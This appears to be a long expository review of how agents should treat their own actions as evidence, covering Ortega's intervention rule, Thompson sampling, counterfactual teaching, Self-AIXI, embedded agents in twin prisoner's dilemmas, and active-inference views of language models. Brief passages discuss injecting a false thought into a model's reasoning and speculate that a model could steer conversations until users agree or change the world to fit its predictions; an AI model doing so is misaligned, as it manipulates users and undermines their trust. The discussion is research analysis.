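A model that acts over many steps has to keep revising its view of the situation, whether it is pursuing a goal or continuing a story. Its transcript mixes text it wrote with text from users and tools. Ortega and several co-authors distinguish the two with the rule that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions but never from having taken them. This rule is the most explicit candidate for the missing causal account. It explains very well why a pure predictor goes wrong when it acts, but it explains less about why RLHF and self-play work.

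### Dropping the likelihood of one's own actions

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) introduces the rule with a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, updates her model, and then simulates the second number by drawing it from the model. The draw reflects what she already believes, so she would not add it to her data. If the source then takes her simulated number as an input and returns a third number that depends on it, the third number is evidence, and she needs the second to interpret it. But she still learns nothing about the source from the probability her model gave to the second number.

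In general, let m be a hypothesis about the hidden facts, together with an account of how an expert who knew them would act. For someone who watches the expert, m gives a transcript of actions a and observations o the probability

Π P(aₜ | m, past) · P(oₜ | m, past, aₜ)

and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of m by this whole product. When the agent picks the actions itself, its choice does not depend on which m is true. The do-operator therefore replaces each factor P(aₜ | m, past) with 1, which leaves

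P(m | do(a₁ … aₜ), o₁ … oₜ) ∝ P(m) · Π P(oₜ | m, past, aₜ)

The actions still appear to the right of the conditioning bar, because what an observation means depends on what the agent did. An empty page of search results is stronger evidence that nothing relevant exists after a careful query than after a misspelt one. But writing the query doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis until the results arrive.

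Reinforcement learning has always followed this rule without stating it. Ortega and colleagues point out that its algorithms normally keep the agent outside the probabilistic model, so an action only selects which distribution of observations applies. Ortega and Braun raise the same point as an objection to their own work, noting that nearly all adaptive control methods ignore causality and still succeed. They reply that conditioning and intervening give the same result when a decision-maker chooses the policy from outside the model. The difference matters when one model assigns probabilities to both actions and observations, as a language model does.

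### Sampling a hypothesis and acting on it

The update tells an agent what to believe but not what to do. Ortega and Braun suppose that a designer has an expert for each possible environment and does not know which environment the agent will face. They ask which single agent stays closest, in average KL divergence, to whichever expert turns out to be the right one. For an agent that only watches, the answer is ordinary Bayesian prediction. For an agent whose past actions count as interventions, the unique answer is

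P(next action) = Σ P(next action | m, past) · P(m | do(past actions), past observations)

They call this the Bayesian control rule. To follow it without computing the sum, an agent can draw one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and act as the expert for that hypothesis would. Each action then has exactly the probability the sum gives it. This procedure is Thompson sampling, which others had used as a rule of thumb.

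An agent faces two slot machines, each with a payout rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and has tried only the first. After w wins in n pulls, the chance that the first machine is better is (w + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after a single winning pull and 5/6 after four wins in a row. If the agent picks each machine with the probability that it is the better one, it still tries the second machine one time in six after those four wins. It needs no separate instruction to explore, and it explores less as it becomes more certain.

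In a simulation with ten machines, Ortega and Braun compared the rule with Gittins indices, a method that calculates the best amount of exploration in advance. The indices did much better early on and about equally well in the long run, but took several hours to compute.

The rule does not maximise expected reward. Ortega and Braun give an example that amounts to a door with two buttons, which opens only after k presses in a row of the correct one. A planner presses one button k times and, if the door stays shut, presses the other k times. An agent that follows the control rule draws a new hypothesis before every press. It gets no evidence until the door opens, so it keeps choosing at random and needs on the order of 2^k presses, which is a thousand or two when k is 10. Keeping the same hypothesis for several presses solves this case, but not one where the required number of presses in a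 row keeps growing. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), a shorter paper on the rule, stresses that it differs fundamentally from choosing the best policy for a given utility.

The agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert only under two conditions. First, the evidence for and against each hypothesis must build up steadily, without runs of luck that could permanently mislead the agent. Second, hypotheses that the agent can't tell apart while following an expert's advice must recommend the same actions. The second condition fails if, for example, two maps of a town agree about everything north of the river, and the expert for each map stays north but takes different streets. The agent then can't learn which expert to follow from anything it sees there.

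### Counterfactual teaching

The Bayesian control rule needs a list of hypotheses, with an expert for each. Nobody can write such a list for conversation. Ortega and colleagues therefore designed a training scheme, counterfactual teaching, that leads a neural network to behave as if it followed the rule:

1. The trainer draws the hidden facts at random and shows them to an expert but not to the model.
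2. The model gives a probability to each possible action, and the trainer samples one.
3. The expert, who also sees the transcript so far, names the action it would have taken.
4. The model pays −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The trainer then discards the expert's action and leaves the model's own in the transcript.
5. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model pays the log-loss on its prediction of the response.
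6. The cycle repeats from step 2.

So the model is scored on an action that nobody took, in a history it produced itself. The five-armed bandit from earlier shows what this changes. The expert still pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, and the payout odds are still 75% and 25%.

When the model opens 1,000 games with arm 1, arm 1 is the best arm in 200 of them, because the model chose blindly. Arm 1 pays nothing in 50 of those 200 games and in 600 of the other 800. The expert then names arm 1 in 30 of the 50 and 60 of the 600, which is 90 of 650 games, or 14%. When the expert opens 1,000 games with arm 1, arm 1 is the best arm in 600 of them, because the expert had a reason to pull it. Arm 1 pays nothing in 150 of those 600 games and in 300 of the other 400. The expert pulls it again in 90 of the 150 and 30 of the 300, which is 120 of 450 games, or 27%.

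A model trained on the expert's records learns 27% and repeats a losing pull too often. Counterfactual teaching gives 14%, the same as the control rule. Ortega and colleagues prove that this match holds in general if the network can represent the solution, but they report no training run to support the scheme. The proof also covers a plain sequence predictor with no special treatment of actions, because its training transcripts already have its own choices in the right places.

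DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues described earlier, uses almost the same loop. But it assumes that the expert has no hidden knowledge, so it adds the new labels to the old ones. In the bandit, this would cause the same error as mixing the trader's records with the model's. Pooling equal numbers of games opened by the model and by the expert would teach the model to repeat the losing pull 19% of the time, which is the wrong rate for both kinds of game.

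Logged demonstrations cannot replace the expert in step 3, because once the model's actions differ from the logged ones, the log has no expert answer to score them against. In the bandit, a trainer could get around this if one arm stays best for a whole game. The expert pulls that arm most often, so the trainer can usually identify it from a long record and then answer on the expert's behalf. But the trainer has to know what kind of fact is hidden, and Ortega and colleagues leave the general case as an open problem.

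The closest current practice to counterfactual teaching is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects a student's own answers. If the teacher reads only what the student reads, this is closer to DAgger. If the teacher also reads documents that settle the question, it is close to counterfactual teaching, but with a different loss. Suppose the student's evidence makes tacos 80% likely, and a teacher who knows the menu names the right dish 95% of the time. Counterfactual teaching would train the student to answer "tacos" 77% of the time, the average of the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation usually penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, so the student that minimises its loss would say "tacos" 85% of the time.

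### Imitation without a list of experts

Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* does not need a designer to supply the hypotheses. The agent considers every program that could generate both its own part of a transcript and the world's, and gives shorter programs more weight. It updates the weights with the intervention rule, so only the world's part counts as evidence. To act, it samples a program according to the current weights and outputs what that program would generate next.

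This is the problem of the two maps again. Two programs can make the same predictions about the world but differ on what the agent should write. The agent's own writing doesn't count as evidence, so nothing the agent experiences can distinguish the two programs. The older control rule avoided this problem because the designer paired each environment with its expert.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)* (Ortega, 2026) solves this problem by having the world demonstrate actions, as a chef does in a cooking lesson. Sometimes the chef makes the next move and sometimes the learner has to, and the learner cannot tell in advance which it will be. The chef's moves come from the world, so they count as evidence. When the learner has to act, the target is the counterfactual action, the move the chef would have made at that point. Nobody observes this move or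 grades the learner against it.

Formally, a coin flip at each such point decides who writes, and the agent writes with probability ρ. The value of ρ may depend on the transcript so far. The flip itself must not depend on what the world was about to write, and the agent must not be able to detect the outcome before committing to its continuation. Ortega then proves that

total expected divergence from the targets ≤ r · (−log w)

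where w is the prior weight of the program that describes the true world, and r is the largest value that ρ/(1 − ρ) takes.

The proof has three steps. First, the agent's mixture includes the true program with weight w, so its total excess log-loss on the world's output is at most −log w. Second, the chef's moves are part of that output, so the same limit applies to the agent's errors in predicting them. Third, a coin decides who moves, so the points where the agent has to act are a fair sample of all the points, and the expected error there is the same as on the chef's turns after adjusting for how often each side moves.

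If the true program is 1,000 bits long and its weight is 2^−1000, then −log w is about 693. If a fair coin decides whether the agent writes each action, and the target is always a single definite action, the agent makes at most about 693 wrong moves on average over an unlimited future. If the agent writes nine times out of ten, the limit is about 6,238.

The learner in the earlier *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also alternates between acting and watching a demonstrator, but its policy decides at each step whether to ask for a demonstration. Ortega's agent does not make that choice, and the proof depends on this.

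The guarantee is only about matching the target, which an agent can do without succeeding. In prize-or-frog, an agent that opens each box half the time matches the expert's record exactly but wins only half its games. Ortega states that the result guarantees neither the best reward nor safety. The agent is also an idealisation, since no computer can run a mixture over all programs.

The protocol fails if the demonstrations cover easy cases but the agent has to act in hard ones, or if some cue reveals whose turn it is. Language models come close to the protocol during instruction tuning, when human-written answers fill the same slot that the model will later fill. After release, the model writes every answer, so ρ is 1, the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite, and the bound places no limit on later errors.

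### Rewards, feedback and self-play

Ortega treats reward as one kind of observation among many, and reward maximisation as one pattern of behaviour the agent can learn. The agent can learn any computable rule for answering prompts, including the optimal policy for a decision problem described in the prompt. But it learns the rule from the world's continuations, so something in the world must already act as a reward maximiser for the agent to copy. This account therefore poorly explains how a policy can outperform everyone in its data.

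Ortega discusses RLHF only in one paragraph on related work, treating human feedback as an observation. The agent's outputs determine which feedback arrives, but only the feedback changes its beliefs. RLHF with a baseline is similar in that an answer whose score equals the baseline leaves the weights unchanged, no matter how often the trainer samples it. Without a baseline, if all scores are positive, each sampled answer would become more likely just because the trainer drew it. This effect averages out over many samples but adds noise.

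RLHF otherwise differs from Ortega's agent. It does not maintain a set of hypotheses or infer which of them is true. It also pushes probability towards high-scoring answers, including ones no demonstrator would write. Ortega's agent has no such pressure and could even work without using rewards.

Ortega's paper does not discuss self-play, which is hard to fit into its scheme. The opponent's moves count as demonstrations because they come from the world outside the player, but in self-play the opponent is a copy of the player, so its moves reflect only the player's own habits. An agent that learned from them would be confirming its own tendencies, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

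AlphaGo Zero is closer to counterfactual teaching, with search in place of the expert. But the search's advantage comes from extra computation, not hidden information, and the causal rule does not cover extra computation.

### One stream of tokens

A language model processes its own tokens and the user's in the same way. Ortega and colleagues argue that such a model has to learn each token in two forms, one for when the model wrote it and one for when somebody else did. Three binary symbols have eight possible histories, but 64 if each symbol is also labeled with its author. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, so the information is there, but nothing in pretraining teaches the model to use it as the rule requires.

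Training on the model's own transcripts could teach it to treat its actions as interventions, as it did in the padlock game of Douglas and colleagues. On their account, developers don't have to build the intervention rule into the model, because it learns the rule from on-policy data. This explains current practice better than the idea that developers build the rule in, and it is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' own proof for plain sequence predictors.

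The extent of the correction depends on what the training objective scores. If the trainer masks tool outputs, the model learns to discount its own earlier guesses only to the extent that trusting them lowers its reward. In single-answer RLHF, each episode ends before the user replies, so a model that keeps assuming "cheeseburgers" after the customer objects loses no reward unless the prompts include such conversations.

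*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives some evidence of how strongly a trained model relies on its own text. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move and added one sentence, worded as the model's own thought, saying that a second look at the grid showed that a different move was correct. Among 201 cases where the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made, the added sentence always changed the model's preferred move when its original choice had a probability below 70%. It did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. The researchers used neutral and supportive sentences as controls, and they attribute the effect mainly to the sentence's content.

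The grid had not changed, so the added sentence was a false report of a new observation. A reasoner that gave no weight to its own words would have looked at the grid again. But trusting such a sentence is usually sensible, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and writes down intermediate results to use later. The intervention rule assumes an agent that has already drawn every conclusion its observations allow and so could learn nothing from its own words. A real model's worked step is partly a choice and partly the result of a calculation, and the rule does not separate the two.

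The rule also requires knowing who wrote what, which is getting harder. If an agent saves a guess to a file and reopens it later, the guess comes back marked as tool output. A web page may contain text that an earlier version of the same model wrote. In a team of agents, one copy's guess reaches another copy as a message from outside. Ortega warns that deployed systems often feed a model's outputs back into its inputs, which can create self-referential loops. Turn markers don't prevent this, because they record only how text arrived, not who wrote it.

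The rule sets the factor P(aₜ | m, past) to 1 because it assumes that the agent's choice is independent of everything hidden. In a team of copies, this assumption is false if the hidden fact is another copy's next choice. Meulemans and colleagues therefore keep the factor, as do some of the variants of AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

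## Treating the model's own actions as predictions about itself

Some theorists model agents that predict their own actions along with the world's responses, so an agent's own choices can change its beliefs. This work builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

### From AIXI to Self-AIXI

AIXI combines universal prediction with planning. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight, so an environment whose shortest program has K bits starts with a weight of about 2^−K. Its forecast of the next observation o after action a is a weighted average over environments ν:

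P(o | past, a) = Σ w(ν | past) · ν(o | past, a)

Only observations change the weights, so AIXI follows the intervention rule. To choose an action, it works through every possible future, assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step. With two actions and two observations, there are about 1.1 trillion possible twenty-step histories. AIXI has to plan again after every observation, and no computer can run the full version.

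*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a self-model, which is a second set of weights, over the policies it might be running, that it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. This choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour. The self-model then learns from it, so the next prediction assumes a slightly better future self. AlphaGo Zero improves in a similar way, by training its network to predict the moves its search prefers.

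The three-card game from earlier shows how this can fail. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose Self-AIXI knows the rules but predicts that it will lay its second and third cards at random. It then estimates a ¼ chance of winning if it opens with a diamond and ½ if it opens with a heart, so it opens with a heart in every game and never observes what it would do after a diamond. This is predictor-policy incoherence again, except that the agent underestimates its own later play instead of assuming an average player's. Planning three cards ahead would fix this. So might a self-model that had learned from other games that the agent always takes the move with the highest estimated value.

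Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under a condition that rules out such traps. Roughly, the gap between the best possible result and the result the self-model predicts must not be much larger after an unusual action than after the usual ones. In the card game, the gap is ¾ after a diamond and zero after a heart. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues later showed that it fails for self-models that range over all programs. Their own convergence proof instead has the agent plan further ahead over time. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three test environments and matched it in two.

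### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions teach it nothing about its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two. Each of their hypotheses is a universe, λ, which gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its observations. After an action a and an observation o, the weights become

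w(λ | past, a, o) ∝ w(λ | past) · λ(a | past) · λ(o | past, a)

The intervention rule sets the middle factor to 1. Meulemans and colleagues keep the factor because an agent and its surroundings can have a common origin, for example when developers deploy many copies of one base model. A preference for short programs also favours universes with such common origins. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, a universe with two copies needs little more than 1,000 bits, while one with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000.

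This can make predictions more accurate. As in Ortega's proof, total excess log-loss is at most −log w, where w is here the prior weight of the true universe. In the example, this limit is about 693 if the agent's prior allows for copies and about 1,386 if the agent treats itself and the other agent as unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues warn that both limits may be loose, so the actual losses need not differ. But they prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, the linked beliefs predict at least as well as the separate ones.

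The main results depend on the grain-of-truth condition, which requires the agent to assign some probability to the universe it lives in, including how it chooses its own actions. If this condition holds, the agent's forecasts converge to the truth, even if the future differs from the past.

In prize-or-frog, the condition shows when learning from one's own choice is harmless. Suppose the agent gives 90% of its weight to a universe in which whoever opens the box knows where the prize is, and 10% to one in which the opener guesses. After opening a box, it puts the probability of a prize at 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 95%. This is self-delusion, because its choices are guesses and it finds a frog half the time. The first frog rules out the universe with the informed opener, and from then on the agent's forecast is one half, as the intervention rule requires. A predictor trained only on the expert's record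 gives no weight to a guessing opener, so it would never identify the right universe, however many frogs it found.

The condition is hard to meet when several agents model one another. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy changes, so agent 2 has to revise its hypotheses, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device, which makes all the forecasts consistent with one another. The device is not computable, and every agent has to consult the same one. They list this sharing as a limitation of their theory, because it builds in some of the agreement that agents would otherwise have to reach themselves.

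### A dilemma between copies

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each chooses without seeing the other's move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats its choice as an intervention keeps the same forecast of its copy whichever action it considers. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability c, it expects to earn 2c by cooperating and 1 + 2c by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for any c, so both copies defect and earn 1 each. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the copy to make the same choice. It expects to earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both copies cooperate and earn 2 each.

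Certainty isn't necessary. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability p, and otherwise cooperates with probability q regardless of what the agent does. Conditioning on the choice gives

cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)q
defect: 1 + 2(1 − p)q

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this to repeated play between two copies that do not know they are copies. The agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation can't explain any cooperation. Suppose each agent starts 25% confident that the other is a copy. In its prior, half of all policies defect in the first round, and half of those defect again in the second. Both agents defect at first. Because a copy always makes the same move and an unrelated player does so only half the time, each matching move raises the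 agent's confidence that it is playing a copy.

| Rounds of joint defection so far | Confidence that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Defect |
| 1 | 40% | Defect |
| 2 | 57% | Cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the third round on. If their initial confidence is too low, they defect forever. For example, if a tenth of the policies in the prior always defect against a defector, the agents' initial confidence must be more than 1/11.

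Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting while the other's strategy stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own model and each model predicts actual play correctly. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium, depending on what the agents believe about moves they never make. Suppose an agent's model gives joint cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and joint defection a probability of ε. The model then predicts that if the agent defects, the other will too, so the agent expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, which is less than it expects from cooperating. If the model instead assigns the ε to the agent defecting alone, the agent expects 3 from defecting and should defect. As ε shrinks to zero, the two models predict the same play,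 so no record of cooperation can show which is right.

A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, requires all agents to share one prior over how their policies are related, which nature or a designer might supply. Meulemans and colleagues prove that without this shared prior, any set of deterministic policies in general multi-agent environments qualifies under the subjective concept if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any deviation leads to disaster and so never find out that it doesn't. The subjective version of the Nash equilibrium has the same weakness. Meulemans and colleagues propose more active exploration as a remedy, but note that random exploration can be unsafe.

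### Whether a choice is evidence

Ortega forbids an agent from learning anything from its own choice, while Meulemans and colleagues permit it because similar agents make similar choices. Philosophers call these positions causal and evidential decision theory, respectively. In prize-or-frog, the two theories eventually give the same answer, because the agent learns from experience that its choice carries no information about the box. They still give different answers when the other agent is a copy, because the two agents' choices really are linked and experience confirms the link.

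The doctor example from earlier is the usual objection to the evidential side. An agent that treated its visit as evidence of illness would stay at home to get the better news, though this would not make it healthier. Defenders answer that the correlation comes from people who went because they felt ill, so an agent that already knows how it feels learns nothing more about its health from deciding to go.

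Meulemans and colleagues accept that the do-operator is right for an agent that stands outside the system it is modelling. An agent inside the world is different, because its deliberation is one of the events in that world and no outside force sets its action. Cutting the link between the action and its causes would discard true information about what the agent's copy will do. A causal decision theorist can accept the forecast of the copy's action and still defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does.

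The same question arises when a training run computes an update. Suppose that two copies of a policy each cooperate with probability p and draw their moves independently. If both copies change together, each gets an average reward of 1 + p, so raising p increases the reward. If the other copy's probability stays fixed at c, the average reward is 1 + 2c − p, so lowering p increases it. Ordinary policy gradients follow the second calculation, because they evaluate a player's sampled moves against a co-player that draws its own moves separately. Self-play in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma therefore leads to defection, even though every update changes both players.

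Treating its own actions as evidence can also make an agent worse at learning about its environment. Suppose the reward always equals the agent's last action, which is 0 or 1. Hypothesis A predicts the reward correctly but models the actions as coin flips. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but models the rewards as coin flips. Both give each round's outcome a probability of ½, so an agent that starts with equal weights never learns that A is right about the reward. After each action, it gives the correct reward a probability of only two thirds. Under the intervention rule, the agent updates only on the rewards, and A has 99.9% of the weight after ten rounds.

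An agent that considers all programs would also have hypotheses that combine A's rewards with B's actions, but this doesn't always solve the problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations with a single universal mixture. It proves that for some action sequences that an adversary could choose but no program could generate, this mixture fails to learn that the reward equals the action, while AIXI's own mixture does learn it. Rescaling the joint mixture's forecasts to add up to 1 restores learning in every deterministic environment, but whether it does so in random environments is an open question.

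This result depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own, and nobody has shown that it would ever choose such a harmful sequence. The paper also describes a compromise that keeps hypotheses about both actions and observations but judges them only by how well they predict the observations.

### The predictor as a starting point

According to Meulemans and colleagues, a pretrained language model already resembles the predictor in their theory, because it forecasts actions and observations in one stream. They therefore object that post-training typically uses the model as a "mere initialization" for the policy, so that its ability to forecast what comes next plays no direct part in the update.

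Suppose two companies' negotiating agents learn from each day's deals. An agent that profited yesterday from a low opening offer will make more low offers, even though the other agent may have since learned to reject them. Meulemans and colleagues want each agent to predict how both agents will change as they learn, and to choose actions by their value given those changes.

This criticism matters less for single answers and mathematics problems, where nothing in the environment adapts to the policy during training. Post-training does keep some of the predictor, through the KL penalty and prediction losses on tool output such as those in the ECHO experiments. But these methods use prediction to keep the policy stable or to teach it about its tools, not to plan around other learners.

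### A test with learning opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, built a small agent on this idea. One network predicts actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and then adjusts the network's forecast of its own move:

π(a | past) ∝ p(a | past) · exp(βQ)

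where p is the self-prediction and Q is the simulated return. This is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, except that β now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. The researchers set β to 0.01. Payoffs in a round range from −1 to 2, so returns over 15 rounds can differ by at most 45, and even that difference would raise the odds of a move by only 57%. The change builds up because the network is then retrained on the games that the adjusted policy played, over 30 phases of 20,000 games each.

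The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which joint cooperation earned each player 1 per round and joint defection earned 0. A lone defector earned 2 and its opponent lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Agents did not know which kind of player they faced.

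Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agents converged to cooperation. They converged to defection instead if they trained only against other learners, or if the researchers told them who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that has to work out its opponent's habits learns to adapt within a game, and another agent can exploit that. For example, an opponent might cooperate 60% of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. The agent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 0.2 per round while the opponent earns 1.4. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and training makes the cooperation more frequent.

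Separate experiments tested these steps. A new agent trained against a frozen, adaptive agent learned to extort it. Two extorting agents then became more cooperative when trained against each other.

The experiment is only weak evidence for self-prediction. A standard reinforcement-learning agent with no model of the future also learned to cooperate in the mixed population, although pairs of its extorting versions sometimes fell back into defection. The cooperation also came from repeated play, in which each agent's moves influence the other's later moves, so a causal reasoner could approve of it. The agents defected when told that they faced another learner, whereas the twin argument suggests that recognising a similar agent should help them cooperate. However, the learners were trained separately and were not exact copies, and nothing in the setup made them expect similar agents to choose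 alike.

Weis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a stable point where every network predicts play perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof assumes that an agent expects the worst possible reward after any action it never takes, so the result has the same weakness as that equilibrium concept.

### Changing beliefs or changing the world

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, explains action as a way of making predictions come true. An organism has a model of what it will sense, and it tries to reduce the difference between prediction and sensation by revising the model or acting on the world. Someone who gives a 90% probability to feeling warm and then feels cold has a log-loss of 2.3. The person can learn to expect cold with 90% probability, or put on a coat and feel warm. Either would reduce the later loss to about 0.1.

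Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit much of this picture. Pretraining corresponds to perception. The model's outputs are actions, because people carry out its plans, software runs its text, and its sentences end up on web pages that may be used to train later models. In 2023, the models lacked a fast loop from action back to perception. New generations appeared about once a year, and the effects of one generation's answers mostly did not feed back into the next one's training.

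They saw web search, learning within a context and RLHF as minimal versions of the loop between acting and observing the results. RLHF lets a model's actions affect its reward, but it does not teach the model what effects its answers had after release. They expected developers to tighten the loop by training on published model outputs, then on conversations with users, and eventually by updating models continuously. Their theory predicts that this would make models more agentic and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody designed them to. Agents that run commands and read the results now close the loop within a single session, but they are a weaker test of the prediction because they are also trained with rewards for completing tasks.

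Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model that reads its own output as input to a person with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest marking which text the model wrote, as Ortega and colleagues do. Acting can also help a model find out what it is. A person watching dozens of security camera feeds could pick out their own image by waving a hand, because only one figure would wave at the same moment. Similarly, a model could learn which effects in the world it caused.

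Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues distinguish generative AI from living things more sharply. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise their view, organisms learn their models through purposeful interaction with the environment, so what they learn is grounded in experience and matters to them. A language model learns from text that others produced. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the feedback loop tightens.

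A faster loop would not by itself give an agent goals. An agent optimized only for accurate predictions could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it. The ECHO agents that fell back on easily predicted commands did something similar. Active inference avoids this problem by giving the organism expectations that it does not revise, such as being warm and fed. Those expectations are its goals, so the theory still needs an explanation of where they come from.

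For a language model, RLHF is one answer. As the earlier derivation showed, maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as matching the fixed distribution p*. In active inference terms, p* is the model's expectation of its own behaviour, and human raters supplied the part that differs from the original predictor. But the formula covers only the model's own answers. If a model also came to expect that users would agree with it, it could reduce its prediction error by learning to predict when they would disagree, or by steering the conversation until they agreed.
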